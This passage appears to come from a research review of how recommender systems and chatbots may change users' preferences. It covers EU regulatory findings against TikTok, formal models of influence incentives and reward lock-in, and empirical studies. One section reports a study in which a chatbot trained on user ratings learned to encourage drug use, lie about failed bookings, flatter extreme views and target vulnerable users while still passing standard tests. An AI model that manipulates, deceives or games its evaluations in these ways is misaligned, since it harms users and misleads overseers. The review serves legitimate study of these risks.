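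NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, has challenged several such laws under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It argues that choosing which posts to show is a form of editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that platforms express themselves when they apply their own content standards, but left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behavior are also expression. A company that insists its feed merely follows users' clicks weakens its claim to be an editor. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of the California law.

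These laws give the choice to parents, who may know a child's ambitions better than a platform does. But a teenager whose parents consent gets the same feed as before, and adults get no protection.

### The European cases of 2026

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against very large platforms, reached its first findings on addictive design, which concerned TikTok. According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Commission found that endlessly "rewarding" users with new videos could push them into "autopilot mode". It suggested that TikTok change the design of its app or risk a fine of up to 6 percent of its parent company's worldwide turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

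On 10 July the Commission issued findings against Meta over addictive design. It also issued findings that month about how TikTok protects minors, as Isola (2026) recounts in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* In September it proposed a KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement when recommending content to children.

The finding of 6 November addresses the recommender most directly. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok broke Articles 34 and 35 by failing to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes" in its For You feed. The more a user watches one kind of video, the more of it the feed supplies. Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender and, as far as they knew, the first such action anywhere (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses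 TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. Officials argue that hundreds of such videos in a row can damage a vulnerable person's mental health, even though a single one may be harmless.

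The Commission also found that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. It therefore wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, not on implicit signals such as how long they watch.

TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The company can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision. Outsiders will find the dispute hard to judge, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them.

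According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg and described by Martin, TikTok made design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10 percent of its users. The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review doesn't show that the changes would have saved him. But it supports one premise of Graff's argument, that companies could choose a less risky kind of influence, since TikTok had already done so for its other users.

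If the Commission prevails, TikTok will have to deal with the objection about unused controls, because a feed that must rely on stated wishes has little information when most people state none. TikTok could ask every user a few questions, or survey some users and predict the others' answers. But those predictions would probably depend on viewing records, and the findings as reported don't settle whether that would be acceptable. Isola expects consequences for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

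### Protecting health and protecting autonomy

The European Commission bases its November finding on the danger to health. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* refers to the mental health of "vulnerable adults and minors" and gives content about sadness, isolation and body image as examples. Alice's party clips probably wouldn't qualify, even if she missed many lessons. The February finding is closer to her case because it concerns people on autopilot, who aren't deciding what to do, whether or not it makes them ill. Articles 25, 27 and 38 protect choice directly, so they also cover users who aren't unwell.

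A rule made to protect health could still protect Alice's autonomy as a side effect. If TikTok gave users' explicit wishes priority over viewing time to protect people at risk of an eating disorder, Alice could use the same change to ask for Spanish.

The Commission objects both to endless repetition in feeds and to the neglect of what users say they want. These objections can conflict when a user asks for the repetition, as in Stray and colleagues' case of a person with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. The Commission will eventually have to decide which objection takes priority in such cases.

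## Why a system may learn to change what people want, and objectives meant to prevent it

Someone who asks her feed for dieting videos may want them because of what it showed her last month. Clicks, surveys and written requests record what people want now, but not whether the platform helped create that desire.

A system can score better on its objective by creating new wishes, as the recommender did when it got Alice interested in a series. Some tastes are also easier to satisfy than others, so a system with a long horizon can score better by moving people towards those tastes.

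### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which each action earns a reward and moves the world to a new state. The reward function normally stays the same throughout. Here it can change, and the system's own actions can help to change it. The model has five parts:

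M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the outside world, such as which videos Alice has already seen.
- Θ (capital theta) is the set of "cognitive states" that the person could be in. A single one is written θ.
- A is the set of actions open to the system, such as showing a party clip.
- T gives the probability of each next state s′ and next cognitive state θ′, given the current s and θ and the system's action a.
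- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to the step from s to s′ through action a.

Alice might score the same evening of party clips −5 by her January preferences and 5 by her June preferences. The model doesn't determine which score counts, so the designer has to choose, even if the model treats her preferences as one more fact about the world.

The cognitive state θ includes moods and beliefs as well as preferences, because current methods for learning reward functions from behaviour can't separate them. A change in θ may therefore be a lasting shift in preferences or only a passing bad mood.

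To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare the system's policy, meaning the rule by which it picks its actions, with a policy of doing nothing. Call the system's policy π and the policy of doing nothing π₀, and let P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) be the probability of each course that the person's cognitive states could take under π. Then:

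- π influences the person if P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀).
- An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

Neither definition implies that influence is bad. A good Spanish teacher, for example, influences her students. The definitions also cover side effects. An objective that rewarded a system simply for behaving at random would create an influence incentive if random behaviour happened to change people.

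It is hard to say what "doing nothing" means for a feed. It could mean showing a blank screen, the latest posts from friends, or whatever the platform showed last year. In one of their examples, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a believer at once, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. Bob's score for each step depends on which views he holds:

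| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original values | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximizes what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, which scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step. The first push costs 100, because Bob still has his original values. Each later push earns 100, because a believer is now doing the scoring. Over a horizon of H steps, the totals are:

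always push: −100 + 100 × (H − 1)

do nothing: 10 × H

With a horizon of two steps, pushing earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so the system leaves Bob alone. With three steps, pushing earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. Each further step widens the gap by 90. A system with a horizon of three or more steps therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objected at the start. The original Bob would not have wanted to see conspiracy material even if he had become a believer.

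A defender of real-time reward could accept this result because Bob ends up satisfied, and if he had minded the change enough, his first score would have been −10,000 instead of −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding up the scores assumes that one person's satisfaction can be compared across time, which philosophers dispute. And if the original Bob may raise his objection to block the change, the converted Bob may raise his approval to force it, and each can keep raising his score in response to the other without end.

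A real platform that counts clicks can't record the original Bob's −100. If he hates a video, he doesn't click on it, so the platform loses about one click when it first tries to change his preferences. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders that use reinforcement learning implicitly maximize real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

### Holding people to their first preferences

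One fix is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. This protects Bob if the system learns his preferences before he comes to believe conspiracy theories. If it learns them afterward, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob about his preferences again every few months might not help, because he will probably give the same answers while the system keeps him in the same state of mind.

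Lock-in can happen in cases less dramatic than conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie wants while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if he would soon have started questioning them. Similarly, a study assistant that held Alice to her January goals would treat her choir as a mistake.

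More surprisingly, this objective can reward a system for changing the preferences it is supposed to serve. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the paper's version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would hate the life. Judged by his initial preferences, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would score every step at −10 by his preferences as a poet. With different numbers, the objective could still favor this policy however miserable it made him.

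Whoever writes the assistant's objective therefore faces L. A. Paul's question about choices that transform the chooser, which is whether earlier or later values should count. Derek might be right to try poetry and find out. But a friend who encouraged him would probably stop once he was plainly miserable, while this assistant would keep encouraging him.

In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and then he drinks two. By his original preferences this is a complete success, worth 0 instead of −1. By his new ones it is worth −5, because he is anxious and still thinks he is falling short. A language app could similarly warn Alice about falling behind until she studies for exactly as long as she had planned in January but feels like a failure.

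### Why changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem

Influence often takes several steps and lowers reward at first, so shortening the optimization horizon seems like a natural remedy. With a horizon of two steps, converting Bob would not have increased the system's total reward. A short horizon also rules out influence that takes longer than the horizon.

Clickbait shows why this isn't enough. A misleading headline gets more clicks today but disillusions readers, who click less afterwards. A system that counts only the next step's clicks chooses that headline every time, because the losses come later. A system with a longer horizon counts those losses too and shows honest news, at least until the final step, when no future clicks are at stake. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

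Long horizons bring back Bob's problem, and Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about when this happens. It covers cases in which the person has two possible reward functions, the effects of the system's actions are certain, only one particular action can cause the change, and the change is permanent. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run. The condition is:

r̄(some policy after the change) − r̄(best policy that never causes the change) > ε

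where ε is a positive number. If it holds, real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. The reason is that the system pays for the change once but gains from it at every later step. If changing Alice's tastes cost 1,000 points and then brought in one extra point per session, a horizon of 500 sessions would protect her and a horizon of 2,000 would not.

The theorem shows that if feeds can change people's tastes, and the new tastes are even slightly more rewarding for the system, a system that looks far enough ahead has an incentive to change them. It doesn't show that feeds can change anyone's tastes.

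Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influencing a person yields more total reward only over a middle range of time horizons. At the start, the system must choose between leaving the person alone, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and influencing them. Influence gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on as its benefits wear off.

| Horizon (steps) | Total from leaving the person alone | Total from influence |
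|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influencing users increases the system's reward only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon from five steps to ten would create an incentive to influence them, while lengthening it from ten to twenty would remove that incentive. A recommender may also have several ways to influence users, such as clickbait and encouraging addiction, and each can increase reward over a different range of horizons. A horizon that removes the incentive for one may create an incentive for another.

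Very short horizons also make systems less useful. A tutoring system that optimizes only for Alice's next answer has no incentive to spend ten dull minutes on verb endings so that she can hold a conversation in March.

### Eight objectives

Since no horizon is safe in general, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose preferences they use for scoring. The table shows the best policy under each objective for Bob, who starts with his original values, and for Derek.

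| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had by then without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
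| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may rate the system worse than doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

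Real-time reward rests on the attractive idea that the person living through a moment should be the one to judge it. A system that maximizes real-time reward even spares Derek, but it converts Bob. Yet forbidding everything that works like Bob's conversion would forbid too much. Diana, another of the paper's characters, is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Her scores are the same as Bob's, 10 and −100 when she is tired, and −100 and 100 when she has energy.

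Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but stop the system from converting Bob. Some would leave Diana in peace too, since nudging someone who doesn't want it can be paternalistic. An objective that depends only on these numbers must treat the two cases alike. Distinguishing them requires other information. For example, Diana may have installed the trainer knowing that it would nag her, while Bob never asked for conspiracy theories.

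Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the model has trouble representing that difference. Its reward functions score what the system does, and they only indirectly express a person's wish about how their own preferences should change. The model is therefore poorly suited to describing Agnes Callard's music student, whose whole aim is to come to love something she doesn't love yet.

Initial reward also fails the student, because it scores her progress by the tastes she is trying to outgrow. The natural shifts objective allows for some growth. If Alice would have discovered singing by June without the feed, the system scores June's recommendations by a singer's preferences. But Derek would still be dreaming of poetry without his assistant, so this objective also leads the assistant to push him into poetry. Diana would still be on the sofa without her trainer, so the trainer never nudges her.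 This objective doesn't reward a system for helping people change in ways they wouldn't have managed alone, which is the point of a tutor or a coach.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence as long as every version of the person approves of the result. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ(π) is the expected total score that a person in cognitive state θ would give policy π. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one where switching to any other passing policy would either help no version of the person or leave at least one version worse off.

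This gives every version of the person a veto, including versions that only the system could bring about. The original Bob vetoes every conspiracy theory and the tired Diana vetoes every nudge, so the system does nothing. In real life, people can reach some state of mind in which they would object to almost any given action. Alice, for example, would veto her own Spanish lesson after a bad day at work. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test may be too cautious, and suggest that if no action passes it, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

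The test can also be too lenient. In the water example, the paper lists frightening Charlie as an optimal policy under ParetoUD, although it marks the result as hard to assess. Frightening him probably passes because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units of water than one. Each version scores both policies from a single state of mind, so none has to compare being calm with being worried.

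Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and want to govern it instead of eliminating it. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. A system would try to improve a person's well-being while staying within several limits. One is a limit on conflict between the layers:

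D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

Here D₀, D₁ and so on measure how strongly the layers disagree at each step, γ discounts later steps, and ε is the most conflict the designer will tolerate. A feed that served Alice's wish to relax by weakening her commitment to Spanish would eventually exceed that limit. Another limit applies to regret, measured by how the person judges the whole course of events at the end.

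These limits describe Alice's case better than a single score does, but they don't help Bob much. Once he is a thorough believer, he regrets nothing, and his wants agree with his values, as they do for Hill's deferential wife. Kanwal and Tran also call for limits on manipulation and on the distortion of beliefs, and Bob would have to rely on those for protection. Their proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment, and someone would still have to choose how much conflict and regret to allow.

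### Predicting shifts and penalizing them

Designers don't need a complete theory of good influence to notice that a new recommender is about to change its users a great deal. Two years before the general model, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a method for checking this before release:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it learns to infer their preferences and predict how these will change.
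2. Simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under the new recommender.
3. Specify some "safe shifts", meaning courses of change that the designers trust to be fairly harmless.
4. Penalize the recommender in training for moving users away from them.

The researchers used two safe courses. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would if the platform picked items at random, which serves as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The training objective then scores each item that a user chooses three times:

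score = value under current preferences + ν₁ × (value under initial preferences) + ν₂ × (value under random-feed preferences)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ (nu) set the strength of the penalty. Suppose both are 1, and after months of scrolling Alice would give a party clip 9 points and a comedy in Spanish 6. In January she would have given them 2 and 5, and if her feed had been random she would now give them 3 and 5. An ordinary recommender picks the clip. The penalized one adds the three scores for each video and picks the comedy, by 16 points to 14, because the taste that the feed has given Alice affects only one of the three.

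Carroll and colleagues tested the method on artificial users whose preferences were points on a circle. These users tended to adopt preferences that would increase their enjoyment of the items they expected to see. Their choices were more predictable in some regions of the circle, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving their preferences there. The table gives average totals, measured with full knowledge of how the users' preferences really changed.

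| Recommender | Value under current preferences (engagement) | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users into one region of the circle, where their choices had no value according to their initial preferences. The one-step recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users close to the safe courses but lost 30 percent of its engagement. The researchers describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

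The penalized recommender was trained to maximize this sum, so its high score is not impressive in itself. In practice, designers never know how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues therefore ran a more useful test, repeating the training using only the model learned from past records. When evaluated on the artificial users' true behaviour, the penalized system scored 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36. The learned model estimated these sums at 15.15 and 7.17. A company relying on that model would have chosen the right system but badly underestimated how poorly the other performed.

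None of these users were real people, and the researchers deliberately chose a setting that rewards manipulation. The method is also limited when it comes to life plans, because its "preferences" are the momentary tastes behind a person's choices, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge don't capture long-term preferences well. The method could detect that Alice's taste for party clips was growing, but it can't represent her plan to learn Spanish.

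The list of safe shifts may also include harmful shifts, and it leaves out some good ones. A random feed still influences people, and that influence may not be harmless. Because no list can be complete, the method penalizes good changes along with bad ones. It would have counted a feed that led Alice to the choir as a departure from the safe shifts.

Users could also limit the drift themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a person's opinion as a number between −1 and 1. If the person clicks, their next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, the opinions of people around them and the recommendation. If they don't click, the average leaves out the recommendation. A simplified example replaces other people's opinions with the person's own last opinion, and gives a weight of 0.4 to the original opinion, 0.2 to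 the last opinion and 0.4 to the recommendation. Someone who starts at 0 and clicks on every recommendation at 1 then drifts to 0.5. If they stop clicking, they fall back to about 0.17 after one step and 0.06 after two.

A "reactive" user in this model clicks less often each time their opinion has moved too far from where it began. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that this limits the drift better than clicking at a fixed rate, and that people who care enough about keeping their opinions are better off, even though they enjoy less content. However, the strategy requires people to notice that they have changed, which Alice did not when she dropped her course. The model also assumes that people drift back to their original opinions once they stop clicking. Friends who keep clicking can still pass on the platform's influence.

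### What trained systems have done

The examples of Bob, Derek and Diana show what an ideal optimizer would do. Real training is clumsier and might never discover such strategies.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether an ordinary learning algorithm would manipulate people's opinions to get more engagement later, which they call user tampering. To detect it, they compare the policy a system has learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what people like. If the two policies ever recommend different things in the same situation, the system is exploiting its influence. This test is narrower than Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence because it leaves out side effects that played no part in the training.

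Their simulated recommender showed 30 political posts in a row to one of five users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a post from either of the other sources. Posts from the opposing side made users more partisan, which raised their chance of clicking on posts from their own side to as much as 75 percent.

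The algorithm learned to polarize every type of user except the centrist. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist posts, which allowed it to identify their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on but which made them partisan enough to click more reliably on left-wing posts afterwards. Kasirzadeh and Evans built this polarizing effect into the simulation, drawing on studies of social media. The result shows that a standard algorithm will find and use such a weakness if people have it, but it doesn't establish whether they do.

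Kasirzadeh and Evans also examined four remedies that other researchers had designed for systems that tamper with their own reward functions. Three of them work only if the person's hidden interests don't affect what the system observes, but a recommender has to observe people's reactions to learn what to recommend. The fourth scores recommendations with a fixed model of the person's interests. If Alice took up politics on her own initiative, such a system would cause lock-in again by continuing to treat her as someone who doesn't care about politics.

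The most detailed evidence on chatbots comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in all four settings:

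- When users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, it encouraged them to give in.
- When a booking failed, it claimed success or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed with even their most extreme views.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.

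In the first and third settings, the chatbot mainly learned to please people as they already were, which is an extreme form of sycophancy. The smoking case comes closest to changing what someone wants, since the user was undecided and the chatbot swayed them to get better ratings later. It is also the least realistic case, because the researchers had arranged for users who took the harmful step to enjoy it and to rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

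Most real users would presumably give a therapy chatbot a low rating if it recommended drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users rewarding such advice. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from clues in their background and gave the harmful advice only to them. Similarly, a study coach trained on thumbs-up ratings might encourage most learners to persist but tell the few who reward permission to quit that they should take a long break.

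This behaviour would not show up in averages. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to catch.

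Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, where the theory predicts stronger incentives. They found no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two steps, but training was too unstable for this result to count strongly against the theory.

Testing such chatbots on real people would be expensive and, in settings like drug use, hard to justify. Williams and colleagues instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings taught language models to mislead real raters about factual and programming questions. The study is evidence that training can teach a model to change what people believe about an answer, but it doesn't show that a model can learn to change what people want from their lives. The more recent papers by Kanwal and Tran and by Mollabagher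 and Naghizadeh don't test on real users either.

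## Whether feeds change people's tastes, goals and careers

Researchers can program simulated users to change in response to a feed, but they need experiments on people to learn whether real users do. A feed could change what users pursue by exposing them to some people and activities and not others. It could also show them friends who seem to be having a better time, making them think less of their own lives. Or it could give them a number to chase, such as likes or followers, that replaces what they originally wanted. The best evidence by far concerns exposure, although much of it is about politics.

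### Political views and the accounts people follow

In 2023, X let users choose between a feed ranked by its algorithm and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The main sample was the 4,965 people who finished. About three-quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

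| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Thinks the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Is unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

Switching on the algorithm moved a combined index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. It didn't change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

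Gauthier and colleagues think the opinions persist without the algorithm because people keep following the accounts it showed them. They compared what participants would see in a chronological feed at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had never switched. This comparison relies on the few hundred participants who installed a browser extension.

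However, the claim that the algorithm's effects persist comes from comparing people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study with people who were using the default. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar differences, but they acknowledge that the two groups may also differ in traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

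European law entitles Alice to a feed that doesn't profile her, but this protects her less if the same thing happens outside politics. If the profiled feed has already led her to follow twenty nightclubs, a chronological feed will still show her their posts.

### What short experiments can miss

Other experiments have found little or no effect. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People used the platforms less, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, by Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an imitation of YouTube. Making the recommendations more or less one-sided had limited effects on participants' opinions.

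These results are evidence against the idea that an evening of slanted recommendations transforms people, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of years of use. Participants in the YouTube experiments watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that temporarily changing someone's feed doesn't undo the effect of earlier recommendations on whom they follow. A chronological feed still contains posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared.

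Small effects are hard to detect as well, as Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier version of the YouTube paper. By a standard rule of thumb, an experiment that splits N people into two equal groups can reliably detect an effect of about:

5.6 / √N standard deviations

The smallest effect that an experiment with 4,000 people can reliably detect is about 0.09 standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.02, researchers would need about 78,000 people. If a feed moved someone by 0.02 every week and the changes added up, the total after a year would be about one standard deviation, a large change. If each change faded before the next, the total would stay close to zero. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases with a single short experiment.

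### Suggested contacts and new jobs

LinkedIn has run much larger and longer experiments that are more relevant to people's life plans because they measured job moves. Its People You May Know feature suggests new connections. In 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly gave members different versions of the feature, which changed how many close and distant contacts they added. The experiments covered more than 20 million people, who made about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs.

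The analysis linked a job move to a connection if the member had been connected to the contact for at least a year and joined a company where the contact had reported working at least a year earlier. Moderately distant contacts helped most. The chance of a job move rose with the number of connections the two people shared, up to about ten, and then fell. Contacts who rarely exchanged messages with the member also helped more than those who often did. The estimated chance that any one connection led to a job move was well under 1 percent.

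Distant contacts also led to more job applications in industries that use a lot of software, while close contacts led to more in industries that use less. A change to the suggestion algorithm could therefore shift many people's careers slightly towards one part of the economy without anyone at LinkedIn intending it.

This is good causal evidence that a recommender can affect careers, but it doesn't show whether people ended up in work they had wanted. If Alice found a job in Madrid through a suggested contact, the contact would have helped her carry out her plan. If someone training as a nurse took a software job the same way, the contact might have drawn them away from their plan or helped them find something they preferred. All of these would appear in LinkedIn's data as successful job moves.

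### Predicted ratings and stated tastes

*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a recommender's prediction changes how much people say they like something. In one experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a comedy and rated it out of five. Those who first saw a made-up prediction that they would give it 4.5 rated it 3.48 on average. Those who saw no prediction rated it 3.22, and those who saw a prediction of 1.5 rated it 2.78. When the researchers described the system as still in early testing, the gap between the high and low predictions shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant.

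A second experiment used a real recommender with 197 people. Raising its prediction by 1.5 points for some people and lowering it by 1.5 for others produced ratings about half a point apart. Showing people the unaltered prediction made no significant difference.

In the first experiment, the false predictions had almost as much effect on people who saw them only after the episode. They therefore seem to have changed how people judged the episode more than how much they enjoyed it while watching. That could still matter, because a recommender that learns from ratings would treat the changed ratings as evidence of taste.

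Most social media feeds don't show predicted ratings, so this effect probably matters more for shops and film sites. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that showing predictions graphically reduced the effect but didn't remove it. *Understanding effects of personalized vs aggregate ratings* (2016) suggests that ranked lists may reduce or even eliminate it. In any case, a rating given minutes after watching an episode isn't evidence of a lasting change in taste.

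### Whether recommendations narrow what people consume

Some researchers describe a "diversity paradox", in which recommenders widen the range of things each person consumes but make people as a whole converge on the same things. The evidence for the effect on individuals is mixed. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on real platforms. In some, recommendations broadened what individuals explored, and in others, including one on Spotify, they narrowed it.

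Barlacchi and colleagues then ran simulations of their own, based on the records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm. They measured each person's diversity with the Gini coefficient:

G = (sum of |wᵢ − wⱼ| over all ordered pairs of items) / (2 × d² × w̄)

Here wᵢ is the number of times the person has consumed item i, d is the number of different items they have consumed, and w̄ is the average of the w's. A higher G means less diversity. If Alice plays four artists five times each, G is 0. If she plays one of them 17 times and the others once each, it is 0.6. The measure ignores how many artists there are, so playing only two artists ten times each also gives 0.

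The researchers used the real records to train the models and to set how many items each person chose per day. They simulated everything else over the following two years. For each choice, a simulated user picked from 20 recommended items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently. The researchers tried eight recommendation algorithms and retrained them regularly on the simulated choices.

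At the end of the two years, users who followed recommendations more often generally consumed a more diverse range of items, especially in music. Among the Amazon shoppers, however, purchases as a whole became more concentrated. With one algorithm, their Gini coefficient was 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everybody always did. An earlier paper from the same group, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* by Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), had concluded from similar results that the feedback loop broadens what individuals buy.

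The 2026 paper reinterprets that finding by following the simulated users over time. The diversity of what each user consumed fell steadily at every adoption rate. Users who relied on recommendations started with more diverse consumption, but it narrowed along with everyone else's.

Simulated users' choices became less diverse even at an adoption rate of zero, when users ignored every recommendation, so the recommendations can't be the whole cause. Part of the narrowing may come from how the simulations modelled independent choice, since 40 percent of the items a user considered were ones that user had often chosen before. These simulations don't establish that recommenders narrow real people's tastes.

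Narrower consumption isn't always bad for a life plan. If Alice gave up three kinds of television to watch only Spanish drama, her viewing would score as less diverse, but the change would be sensible for her. Narrowing is more worrying for a teenager who doesn't yet know what there is to choose from.

### Comparison with friends

In Graff's fictional story, comparing herself with friends makes Alice dissatisfied enough to buy concert tickets. Each step is plausible, but the experiments on X, YouTube and LinkedIn didn't test this sequence.

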